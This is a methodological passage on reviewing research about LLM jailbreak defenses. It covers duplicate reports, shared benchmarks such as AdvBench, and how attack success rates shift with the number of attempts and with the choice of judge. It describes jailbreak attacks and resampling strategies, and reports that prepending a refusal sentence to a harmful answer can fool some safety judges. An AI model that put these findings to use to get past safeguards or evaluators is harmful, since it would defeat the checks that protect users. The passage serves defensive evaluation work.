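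arXiv published no figures on how many of these reviews were machine-written, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, made their own estimate. They ran two detectors of machine-written text, mostly on titles and abstracts. One of them wrongly flagged 13 percent of computer science reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT had spread, and they corrected its later results for this. For 2023 to 2025 the corrected estimate was 21.4 percent of reviews and 14.0 percent of other papers. Reviews are a minority of papers, however, so in absolute numbers the machine-written papers of other kinds outnumbered the machine-written reviews almost six to one. This is good evidence that the rule addresses only a small part of arXiv's problem. It doesn't show that the rule is useless, since a review with nothing new in it may waste more of a moderator's time than a machine-polished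 experiment.

The restriction affects the search for surveys but has little effect on the search for defense studies, because it doesn't apply to papers that report new experiments. Elazar and Antoniak classified 15.2 percent of papers in arXiv's Cryptography and Security category as reviews, and those reviews had the highest estimated rate of machine-written text among the ten categories they examined. Some of these surveys will now reach readers only when a journal publishes them, and others will appear elsewhere. Ambrosino's review, for example, is on Zenodo, a general research repository. Enforcement seems incomplete. Correia and colleagues posted their review on arXiv in January 2026, three months after the announcement, and its arXiv record lists it only as submitted to a journal.

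### Curated reading lists

Many researchers start with a curated list rather than a database. These lists are collections of papers whose compilers don't state how they searched or what they left out. Volunteers keep many of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Usually anyone can propose an entry, including the paper's own author, and the list's maintainer decides whether to add it. GitHub preserves the history of edits, so readers can recover deleted entries. But if a paper was never listed, readers can't tell whether the maintainer rejected it without comment or never saw it.

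NIST's references are a more official example of a curated list. A small group of experts chose them, and according to Correia and colleagues, they picked prominent examples to illustrate a classification and did not try to survey the literature. Of the 33 papers that the NIST report contributed, 19 (58 percent) met the entry criteria, compared with 52 of the 217 from Scopus (24 percent). For the time it takes, an expert's list is probably the best reading available. But a reviewer also needs the fifth study of the same filter, especially if it found no benefit, and an expert looking for clear illustrations has little reason to include it.

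Hong and colleagues do not name the bibliographies they used where they describe their collection, so a reader cannot check who compiled them or which of the 272 papers came from them. Hong and colleagues also drew on earlier surveys, and they cite Correia and colleagues among the surveys they compare with their own. Papers can pass from an expert's list into a review and then into the next collection, so a paper the expert overlooked may be missed at every later stage too.

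Lists are also slow to include evidence that a defense has failed. Correia and colleagues offer their tables as a catalog for developers, with columns for each defense's results, its code and whether it works with any model. In the text, they say that one form of Spotlighting, a prompt injection defense, cut attack success to near zero on some tasks. The catalog does not cite Nasr and colleagues, who had by then broken Spotlighting with an adaptive attack. Spotlighting has several forms, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but a developer choosing a defense would want to know about both. The catalog's August 2025 cutoff only partly excuses the omission, because the team included two defenses from after that date. A column for later attempts to break each defense would fix this, although someone would have to keep it up to date.

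### Measuring how much two lists overlap

A reviewer who consults several lists may be reading the same papers over and over. A measure called the corrected covered area, which medical researchers devised for comparing reviews, shows how far this is so. Picture a grid with a row for each paper, a column for each list, and a tick wherever a list contains a paper. With r rows, c columns and N ticks, the measure is

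(N − r) / (rc − r).

Every paper in the grid has at least one tick, so N − r is the number of repeat appearances. The maximum possible number of repeats is rc − r. The score ranges from zero for lists with no papers in common to 100 percent for identical lists.

Suppose one list of defense papers has 60 entries, another has 50, and they share 20. Together they have 110 entries but only 90 different papers, so the corrected covered area, a measure of overlap, is (110 − 90) / (2 × 90 − 90), or 22 percent. Medical researchers usually call anything above 15 percent very high. That label sounds too strong here, because 70 of the 90 papers are on only one list, and a reviewer who read just the longer list would miss 30 papers.

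The measure is more useful when lists agree. Suppose a third list copies the first exactly. The ticks rise to 170 while the number of papers stays at 90, and the corrected covered area doubles to 80 / 180, or 44 percent. A filter that appeared on two lists may now appear on three, which looks like wider recognition even though nobody has tested it again. Papers can overlap in a similar way when several report the same experiment, and reviewers need other methods to deal with that.

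### Estimating how many papers are missing

The overlap between two lists also gives a clue to how many papers are on neither. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many of the fish are marked. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about a third of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and for two lists with n1 and n2 papers, of which m are on both, the estimated total is

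n1 × n2 / m.

In the invented example this is 60 × 50 / 20, or 150 papers. The two lists together contain 90 different papers, so about 60 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists share only 20 papers. A standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 110 to 185 papers, which would leave 20 to 95 undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a paper no more likely to be on the other. Copying violates this assumption and lowers the estimate, because it increases the overlap without adding any papers to the combined total. Suppose there really are 150 papers, and the maintainer of the shorter list copies another 20 entries from the longer one. The shorter list now has 70 papers, 40 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 60 × 70 / 40, or 105. The two lists still contain 90 papers between them, but the estimated number missing has dropped from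 60 to 15.

Maintainers of curated lists who hear about papers from the same conferences and social media accounts will list the same famous papers and miss the same obscure ones, even if they don't copy each other. It is therefore safer to treat an estimate of the number of studies based on these lists as a minimum.

The opposite error occurs when two sources cover different kinds of papers. Correia and colleagues report that nearly 70 of their 88 studies are not in the NIST report. Since 19 came from NIST, leaving 69, Scopus and NIST seem to have had almost no included studies in common. With none in common, the formula would divide by zero, and with just one, it would give a total of about 1,000 studies. There may well be many more than 88, but the estimate would be so high mostly because Scopus covers peer-reviewed work while NIST also cites preprints.

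A curated list is most useful to a reviewer as a test of the search. Before screening, the team can pick out the eligible papers on the list and check how many its search has found. In this case, the check would have shown that the search had found almost none of the 19 papers from NIST's list, in time for the team to add arXiv and more search terms.

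## Removing duplicates and counting independent evidence

A search across arXiv, OpenReview and conference proceedings will return many experiments more than once, for example as a preprint, a workshop paper and a longer published version. Reviewers have to remove these repeats before they count the studies. The remaining studies may still not be independent, because experiments that use the same harmful requests on the same models can share the same errors.

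### How duplicates inflated a drug's benefit

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured how much repeated reports can distort the evidence. While reviewing ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting after surgery, they found three publications of one large trial. They then collected 84 reports of randomized trials and found that 23 of them came from nine trials, so 14 reports (17 percent) were repeats. The published total was 11,980 patients given ondansetron, but the real number was 8,645, so 28 percent of the published total was duplicated.

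The repeats also made the drug look more effective. In 19 original trials of one common dose, for every 100 patients treated, the drug prevented vomiting in 15.6 who would have vomited on a placebo. Adding six duplicate reports of three of those trials raised that figure to 20.4, an increase of 31 percent. The team used the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the drug for one to benefit. It fell from 6.4 to 4.9, or by 23 percent.

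The number needed to treat was 3.9 in the three trials with duplicates and 9.5 in the other 16, so counting the duplicates again would make the treatment look more effective, as well as making the estimate look too precise. Something similar could happen with jailbreak defenses if teams publish their most impressive results in more venues.

The ondansetron duplicates were hard to spot. Four pairs of matching reports had no author in common, and some reports of the same trial gave different numbers of patients. The manufacturer's list of trials didn't separate originals from repeats. Tramèr and colleagues counted a report as a duplicate only if they had a cross-reference, confirmation from the authors or manufacturer, or closely matching data. Researchers who publish defenses usually have no reason to hide that a conference paper began as a preprint, so simpler checks will catch most of their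 repeats.

### Linking reports to studies

Reviewers can start by matching identifiers. A preprint keeps its arXiv number when its authors revise or retitle it, and only the version suffix changes. A published paper usually has a DOI, a permanent code for a document, which differs from the preprint's number. A link to the same code repository in both papers is a strong hint that they are versions of the same work.

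Next, reviewers compare titles and authors after converting them to lower case and stripping punctuation and accents. A person should check each proposed match, because one paper can appear under two titles and different papers can have similar titles. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) first called their paper *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*. Its poster page at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later used the title *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, with the same poster number. The author lists also differ, since the poster page has nine names, while the version in the proceedings has ten and drops one author's first initial.

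Similar titles can also belong to different studies, so software that merges records with similar titles could delete real evidence. Correia and colleagues cite five papers whose titles include some version of "defending large language models against jailbreak attacks", and each presents a different defense. One of these defenses is SmoothLLM, which sends several randomly altered copies of each message to the model and follows the majority outcome. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) presents another defense, which rewords the message while preserving its meaning. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's *Towards Realistic Guarantees* has SmoothLLM in its subtitle, but it analyzes SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee and replaces an assumption that they say rarely holds in practice.

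The last step is to link the reports by experiment. For each report, the reviewers list the defense's settings, the model version, the requests, the attack, the judge, and the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the defense. Two reports that agree on all of these across several models almost certainly describe the same experiment. Agreement on a single number is weak evidence of this, because 100 requests can only give whole percentages and two experiments will sometimes match by chance. Authors may also copy a rival's result from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the test, so that one experiment's result appears in two papers.

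If the match is still unclear, the reviewers can ask the authors. They should then group all reports of the same study and keep every one, since a workshop paper may describe a setting that the final version leaves out.

### SmoothLLM through its versions

Robey, Wong and colleagues posted the *SmoothLLM* preprint on October 5, 2023. In the abstract on the NeurIPS site, they call SmoothLLM the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks and report that it cuts the attack success rate on many popular models to below one percentage point and "avoids unnecessary conservatism".

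By the June 11, 2024 revision, the abstract of the *SmoothLLM* preprint no longer included the one-point figure. It reported the best results so far against four named attacks and acknowledged a "small, though non-negligible" loss of ordinary performance. Two of the four attacks first appeared as preprints in April 2024, so the experiments on them must postdate the original submission. The abstract of the 2025 journal version describes "an algorithm" rather than the first algorithm, and claims only "improved robustness".

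A search could return the preprint, the conference abstract and the journal article as three records, but they describe one study, to which the team added tests as new attacks appeared. The softer wording of one abstract doesn't show that the measured rates changed. The catalog by Correia and colleagues, which cites the preprint as a 2024 work, still lists success rates below one percent for GCG, a white-box attack. With the defense, its success rate fell from 51 to 0.1 percent on Llama 2 and from 5.6 to 0.8 percent on GPT-4. The abstracts differ mainly in how far the team generalizes from results like these, so a reviewer who extracted only the headline claim would get a different answer from each version.

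### Which version's numbers to use

The protocol should specify which version of a paper to use before anyone compares the results. A sensible default is the latest peer-reviewed version, because its authors have had the most time to find mistakes. If they later post a correction, the reviewers should use that instead. If a later version omits a model or an attack, the reviewers should keep the earlier result and record the omission.

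Tramèr and colleagues instead treated the full report of a multicenter trial as the original, or the first publication if there was no such report. This rule suits a finished drug trial, whose patients don't change after publication, better than a preprint, whose authors may still be running experiments.

The choice of version can matter even for a well-known defense. Zou and colleagues train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. Their preprint reports that this cut the ASR of a Llama 3 model from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack. Correia and colleagues' catalog lists 39 and 2 percent for the same model, which makes the remaining risk look about half as large. The catalog names the benchmark but not the attacks included in the average, so a reader can't tell whether the gap comes from a revision,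 a different selection of attacks or a copying error. Recording the version and table that each number came from would prevent this uncertainty.

Reviewers should also prefer tables or released data to descriptions of the results. For example, in the June 2024 text, Robey and colleagues credit two of their three ways of altering characters with bringing the ASR below 1 percent, but in a figure caption they credit the third.

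### Separate studies with shared materials

Even after removing repeats, a reviewer may have much less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. Correia and colleagues found that 25 of their 88 studies used the GCG attack or AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that GCG's developers released with it. The next most common attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, appeared in 11 and 10 studies. Most of the models were versions of Llama or GPT. For 18 of the 25 GCG/AdvBench studies, the catalog lists a result on Llama or on Vicuna, a modified version of Llama.

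Averaging many studies reduces errors that vary from study to study, but not an error that they all share. Suppose the AdvBench prompts are unusually blunt, so that a filter recognizes them more easily than it would recognize real misuse. Every study that tests a filter on AdvBench will then overestimate the filter's benefit, and pooling 25 of them will give a precise estimate that is too high. Similarly, if a defense happens to work well with the way Llama was trained to refuse, many tests on Llama won't reveal that it works poorly on other models.

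Two defenses are easier to compare when they are tested on identical prompts, because neither benefits from an easier set. However, studies that appear to share materials can still differ in ways that limit the comparison. Correia and colleagues describe three studies that all used Llama 2, AdvBench and PAIR, and found that even the ASR without any defense differed among them. The studies had used different portions of the data, model variants and settings.

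Moving to another benchmark may not provide fully independent evidence either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries, and Kaur concludes that the two sets cover a narrow and partly redundant range. But on other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so the evidence for redundancy is mixed. Because most of the real queries were ordinary requests, the comparison can't show how closely either benchmark resembles real attacks.

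### The design effect

Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in similar groups. Benchmark authors often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of ideas, and a model that refuses one wording is likely to refuse the others. With families of m prompts on average and a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated prompts that would provide as much information. A correlation of 0 means results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and a correlation of 1 means every prompt in a family gives the same result.

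Kaur gives an example with families of 10 prompts and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. At an ASR of 15 percent, the 95 percent margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size falls to about 153. Both cases are illustrations, not measurements of AdvBench, and researchers rarely report the correlation a reviewer would need. Kaur also warns that using the effective sample size in an ordinary formula for percentages gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

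Repeated answers to one prompt form a family too. Kaur cites Anthropic's test of Claude 2, which used 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, so its 1,640 responses are not independent. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, an invented figure, the design effect would be 3 and the effective sample size about 547. Attempts by an adaptive attacker are even more closely connected, because each one depends on the last reply. Kaur would count an expert's sequence of 100 such attempts as one trial, so allowing an attacker more attempts doesn't by itself enlarge the sample.

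The formula also applies roughly when whole studies share materials. Suppose 25 equally precise studies have errors with a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3, or 8.2, so together they are worth about three independent studies. Adding more studies with the same correlation would never bring the total above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. A new study with different requests and another family of models would probably add more than ten more studies that use AdvBench and Llama.

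### Reruns of a defense by later authors

Researchers who propose a new defense usually test older ones alongside it. Each of these tests is a separate experiment, so it counts as a new study of the older defense even if the paper is mainly about the new one. Tests by a new team can show whether the original result depended on choices the defense's inventors made, although the team often uses the same benchmark and models.

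The new team, however, wants its own defense to win. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* follows the usual pattern, in which the new method achieves the best tradeoff of all those compared. A team may spend weeks tuning its own method and only an afternoon installing a rival's. To run SmoothLLM, for example, a team must choose how many copies to make, how many characters to alter and how many copies must agree. A poor choice, even an honest one, could make SmoothLLM look ineffective or damage ordinary answers.

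For example, Zou and colleagues compared their defense on a Mistral model with R2D2, a Mistral model already trained to resist GCG. The average attack success rate was 9.8 percent with their defense and 31.7 percent for R2D2. However, R2D2 did better against multilingual attacks and against GCG itself, where the rates were 7.8 percent for R2D2 and 11.2 percent with their defense. Results that favor a rival defense are fairly credible because researchers have no incentive to produce them.

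The unfavorable results for R2D2 are harder to interpret. The team chose its own defense's settings using part of HarmBench, the benchmark it then used for the comparison, whereas R2D2 was already finished. R2D2 had also gone through different basic training from the undefended Mistral model, so the gap between those two models doesn't isolate the effect of the defense. The team also had ties to R2D2, which came from the HarmBench project, because Zou, Phan and Dan Hendrycks worked on both papers. Those ties probably made the team less likely to set up R2D2 carelessly, but they also make the rerun less independent than it first appears.

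For each rerun, reviewers should record which team ran it, whether the team used the original code and settings, and whether it tuned the older defense as much as its own. Reviewers should not ignore reruns, because Correia and colleagues point to only two works that compared several defenses under controlled conditions. A rerun is most convincing when the team reproduces the original result before changing the attack, because a later failure is then unlikely to come from a faulty installation.

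## What an attack success rate measures

Once reviewers know which studies are separate, they copy each study's results onto a form. One of these results is the attack success rate (ASR), a single percentage that depends partly on how it was measured. Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and report very different ASRs if one allows more attempts at each request or uses a more lenient judge. A reviewer who copies only the percentages can't tell these differences from real differences between defenses.

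### The quantity behind the percentage

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) apply the statistical distinction between an estimate and an estimand to attack success rates. In a drug trial, the survival rate among the participants is an estimate. The estimand is the quantity the researchers want to know, such as the three-year survival rate among all patients who might take the drug. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and its estimand depends on the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources.

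The team sets two requirements for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing. A comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however large the trials were. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. A narrow confidence interval guarantees neither, because it reflects only chance variation in the sample.

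An attack success rate can be invalid because the "harmful" requests used to measure it aren't harmful. An earlier comparison of attacks used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies, and the models it tested complied with 31 to 52 percent of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests in the political category and found that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited complying with only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Such requests are especially misleading in a defense study, because when the defended model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the study counts the refusal as a prevented jailbreak.

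### How the number of attempts changes the estimand

Most ASRs are the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attempts. Suppose a request counts as a success if at least one of K attempts works, and each attempt independently works with probability p. The chance of success on that request is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With a 1 percent chance per attempt and 392 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98 percent.

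The paper that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation reported an attack success rate of 89 percent on a Llama 2 model, against 31 percent for the older attack GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the GCG figure was based on one final response per request. Both percentages may be correct, but they don't show which attack is better.

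The same arithmetic affects how effective a defense appears. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10 percent to 1 percent (invented numbers). The ASR would fall by nine tenths in a test with one attempt per request, but only from almost 100 percent to 98 percent in a test with 392 attempts.

The formula alone can't convert one kind of ASR into the other, because requests differ in difficulty. If 1 percent of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, the ASR is 1 percent after both one attempt and 392. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to model how difficulty varies across requests and predict the ASR after many attempts.

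Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they sent 100 requests to Llama 2 models and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures. When a request counted as a success if at least one of 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

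Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as often as a sophisticated attack. The team sent each of the 160 requests from the earlier comparison to a Llama 2 model 50 times, unaltered and at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83 percent of them. The best of the 17 attacks in that comparison had reached 88 percent on this model with about 50 attempts, although a different judge scored it. Any study that allows many attempts should therefore also report the success rate from repeating the plain request the same number of times.

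*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. If each independent attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an ASR of 99.9 percent under the at-least-one rule and 0.1 percent under the all-attempts rule. The all-attempts rule is a reasonable test of an attack's reliability, but a company trying to keep its model from producing even one set of weapon instructions needs the at-least-one rule.

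Changing the number of responses an attack is allowed per request can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the model Vicuna. DeepInception scored 32 percent with one response per request, and the other attack scored 64 percent with up to 25. When the team allowed each attack five responses, DeepInception scored 66 percent and the other attack 16 percent. The change also cut the other attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

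### What counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues also used three judges to score eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests from the AdvBench set. The simplest judge, keyword matching, counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, one attack type succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0 percent) and ranked first of the eight. Another judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted four successes for the same attack (2.7 percent) and ranked it last.

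The team read this attack's final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 only restated the request. This is strong evidence that keyword matching greatly overstated the attack's success. The 2.7 percent figure is less certain, because nobody had checked that model judge against human labels.

A lenient judge and many attempts per request make the problem worse. When the team sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 once, unaltered, keyword matching found no successes. After 100 responses to each request, keyword matching counted every request as a success, while the model judge counted half. One author read the responses informally and judged about 42 percent of the requests successful.

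Even careful judges may define success differently. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list published studies that count a response as a success if it doesn't refuse, if it violates a company's policy, or if it directly answers the harmful question. They collected 330 responses without an explicit refusal and labeled 73 of them (22 percent) as complete answers. The error rates they report imply that one existing judge counted 305 of the 330 responses (92 percent) as successes and another counted none. The first judge was designed to count incomplete help, which is defensible because partial instructions can be dangerous, but its ASR can't be compared with one that counts only complete answers.

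### Correcting for judge error

Judges also make mistakes by their own definitions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. If a is the true success rate, the judge flags TPR × a real successes and FPR × (1 − a) failures, so

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks on each system truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge's TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, which gives an ASR of 0.60. On the second, they are 0.76 and 0.16, which gives an ASR of 0.46. The scores differ because the judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

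In one cited case, the choice of judge determined which model looked safer. The same attack scored 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet under a model judge.

A reviewer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, using a sample of human-labeled responses to estimate the two error rates. As an invented example, suppose a defended model has an observed ASR of 10 percent, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.08. The true rate is then 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4 percent, and false alarms account for almost eight of the ten percentage points observed.

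If the observed ASR without the defense was 60 percent and the judge's error rates were the same, the corrected rate is about 63 percent. The correction therefore raises the estimated benefit of the defense from 50 to 61 percentage points. When the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defense, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Such a judge makes the benefit look smaller but can't make it look like a harm if its TPR exceeds its FPR.

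The same reasoning applies to a comparison between two versions of a defense. The direction of an effect within one study is often more trustworthy than its size. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested whether adding a decoy image to a request strengthens a defense called ECSO. Four judges scored the same stored responses to requests with and without the image, all with ECSO in place. On the attack that divided the judges most, their ASRs differed by a factor of two to four, but all four found that the image significantly reduced jailbreaks. The same reasoning may explain why they agreed on the direction of the effect.

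### How accurate the judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that people had already labeled. By majority vote of the labelers, about 45 percent were successful jailbreaks. Gao's reported error rates imply ASRs of about 53, 36, 8 and 3 percent for the four judges. The highest came from a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, which caught 97 percent of the real successes but also counted about 16 percent of the failures as successes. The others came from small general-purpose models, which missed between 35 and 94 percent of the real successes. Gao did not tune these models' instructions, so better wording might have helped.

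*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favorable results. It compared six judges on two human-labeled sets, including Huang and colleagues' 330 responses. The best judge, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 percent of one set and 95.2 percent of the other, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent.

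The most discouraging result is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges were right only slightly more often than chance. But the team labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved them from labeling thousands of obvious refusals but left mostly difficult cases. It also means we can't tell from the study how many real jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed.

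All four studies tested the HarmBench classifier, and its agreement with human labels depended heavily on which responses it had to judge.

| Study | Responses judged | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the classifier's own validation set | 90% |
| Mu | 400 from four models, including refusals | 88% |
| Huang and colleagues | 330 without an explicit refusal | 80% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Already flagged by StrongREJECT; plain requests to two models | 45% and 58% |

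The studies also used different labeling rules, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if a paper cites 90 percent accuracy from the judge's original validation, that figure is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the paper's own responses.

A judge's name isn't enough to identify it, because the same scoring instructions can be run on different models. Huang and colleagues and Mu both ran StrongREJECT's instructions on the same 330 responses. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are real successes) with the true positive rate (the share of real successes that are flagged). Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and got an F1 score of 37.5 percent, while Mu used a Qwen model altered to refuse less and got 85.0 percent.

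### When the correction fails

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies every other error when the judge is weak. It is also imprecise when the ASR is close to the FPR, as it often is for a good defense. In the invented case, suppose the 10 percent ASR came from 20 successes in 200 requests. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 8 percent. If the FPR of 0.08 came from only 100 labeled failures, its interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.15, and any FPR above 0.10 would make the corrected ASR negative.

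The most serious problem arises when the judge makes different errors on defended and undefended responses, which is likely because many defenses change how a model writes. For example, the defense by Zou and colleagues can make a model produce incoherent text when it starts to give harmful help. In the invented case, the true ASR would be 5.9 percent if the judge's FPR on the defended responses were 0.05 instead of 0.08, and zero if the FPR were 0.10.

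A defense can also cause the judge to miss successful attacks. Gao tested this by adding a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged. The three general-purpose models used as judges reversed their verdicts in 39 to 88 percent of cases, although the highest figure rests on only 16 responses. With these judges, a defense that only taught a model to apologize before complying could appear to prevent a large share of jailbreaks. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

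Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a correction for judge error can rank two systems in the wrong order if it applies the same error rates to both. Fiedler used judges to grade two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and a correction that used the same error rates for both ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. These were ordinary exam questions, but the lesson applies directly to jailbreak defenses. People need to label a sample of responses from both the defended and the undefended model. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test any defenses, so their study can't show how large the difference in judge error usually is.

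Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common successes are. In the invented case, the judge's precision is 95 percent on the undefended model and 22 percent on the defended one, even though its TPR and FPR are the same for both. A reviewer who applied the undefended model's precision to the defended model would correct 10 percent to 9.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

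Repeated attempts also produce more false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge's errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1 percent would lead it to wrongly count 39.5 percent of requests as successes after 50 failed attempts at each. Reviewers therefore need error rates for the whole procedure, including how it chooses among responses. Schwinn and colleagues tested an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for precision and the lowest afterward.

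### Reporting a distribution of ASRs

Even with a fixed judge and set of requests, one attack may have dozens of possible settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report the ASR for every setting they tested, along with two summaries. The variant sensitivity measure is

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is zero if every setting works equally well and approaches one if only a few work. Union coverage is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded.

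One study tested 36 settings of a single attack on Mistral 7B. The best setting had an attack success rate (ASR) of 81 percent and the mean was 16 percent, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80. Every request got through under at least one setting, a union coverage of 100 percent, so the best setting missed 19 percent of them. On a Llama 3.1 model, the best setting had an ASR of only 17 percent, but union coverage was 43 percent.

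One objection is that attackers will use whatever works best, so the highest ASR is the one that matters. Maple and colleagues reply that an attacker can also try several settings, so the best single setting underestimates the danger. This is a good argument for reporting union coverage. The case for the mean is weaker because the mean depends on which settings the researchers included, and adding 20 ineffective settings would lower it without making anyone safer.

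Reports of union coverage must also state the attempt budget, since 36 settings give the attacker at least 36 attempts at each request. False alarms can accumulate across those attempts. Maple and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, and at the false positive rate of about 0.16 found in Gao's data, false alarms alone would almost guarantee a union coverage of 100 percent. That rate can't have applied throughout their experiment, because 15 of the 36 settings on Mistral scored zero. But they don't report the classifier's error rate on their own responses, so readers can't tell how many of the 100 successes were real.

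The useful comparison for a defense is union coverage (the share of requests that succeed in at least one setting) with and without it, using the same settings and number of attempts. Reviewers can calculate this only if the researchers release the outcome for each request in each setting, because two settings with ASRs of 30 percent could together cover from 30 to 60 percent of requests.

### An extraction form

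Nguyen and colleagues list the records another team would need in order to check an ASR. The form below adapts their list to defenses and adds the remaining outcomes from the protocol. The example entries are invented and continue the earlier case of a filter tested on 200 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

| Field | What to record | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Report version and table | Conference version, main results table |
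| Model | Exact version, system prompt, temperature | Version 2.1, no system prompt, 0.8 |
| Defense | Version and settings | Filter 1.0, blocks at a score of 0.5 |
| Harmful requests | Source, number, selection rule, near-duplicates | 200 drawn at random from one benchmark; duplicates not checked |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge of the defense, budget | Messages only, no knowledge, one attempt |
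| Attempts | Responses per request in each arm, stopping rule | One in each arm |
| Counting rule | One attempt, at least one of K, or all K | One attempt |
| Success criterion | Non-refusal, policy violation, partial or complete help | Complete help |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions, threshold, any role in guiding the attack | Named classifier, default threshold, no role |
| Judge error | TPR and FPR in each arm, and how people sampled the responses they labeled | Not reported |
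| Attack results | Successes and requests in each arm, with outcomes for each request if available | 120 of 200 without the filter, 30 of 200 with it |
| Other settings | Every setting tested, with best and mean ASR and union coverage | Not reported |
| False refusals | Source and number of harmless requests, refusals in each arm, who decided | 10 of 500 without the filter, 60 of 500 with it; keyword matching |
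| Ordinary performance | Test used and scores in each arm | Not reported |
| Expense and delay | Added cost and time per answer | 0.2 seconds |
| Repetition | Number of complete reruns and spread of results | One run |

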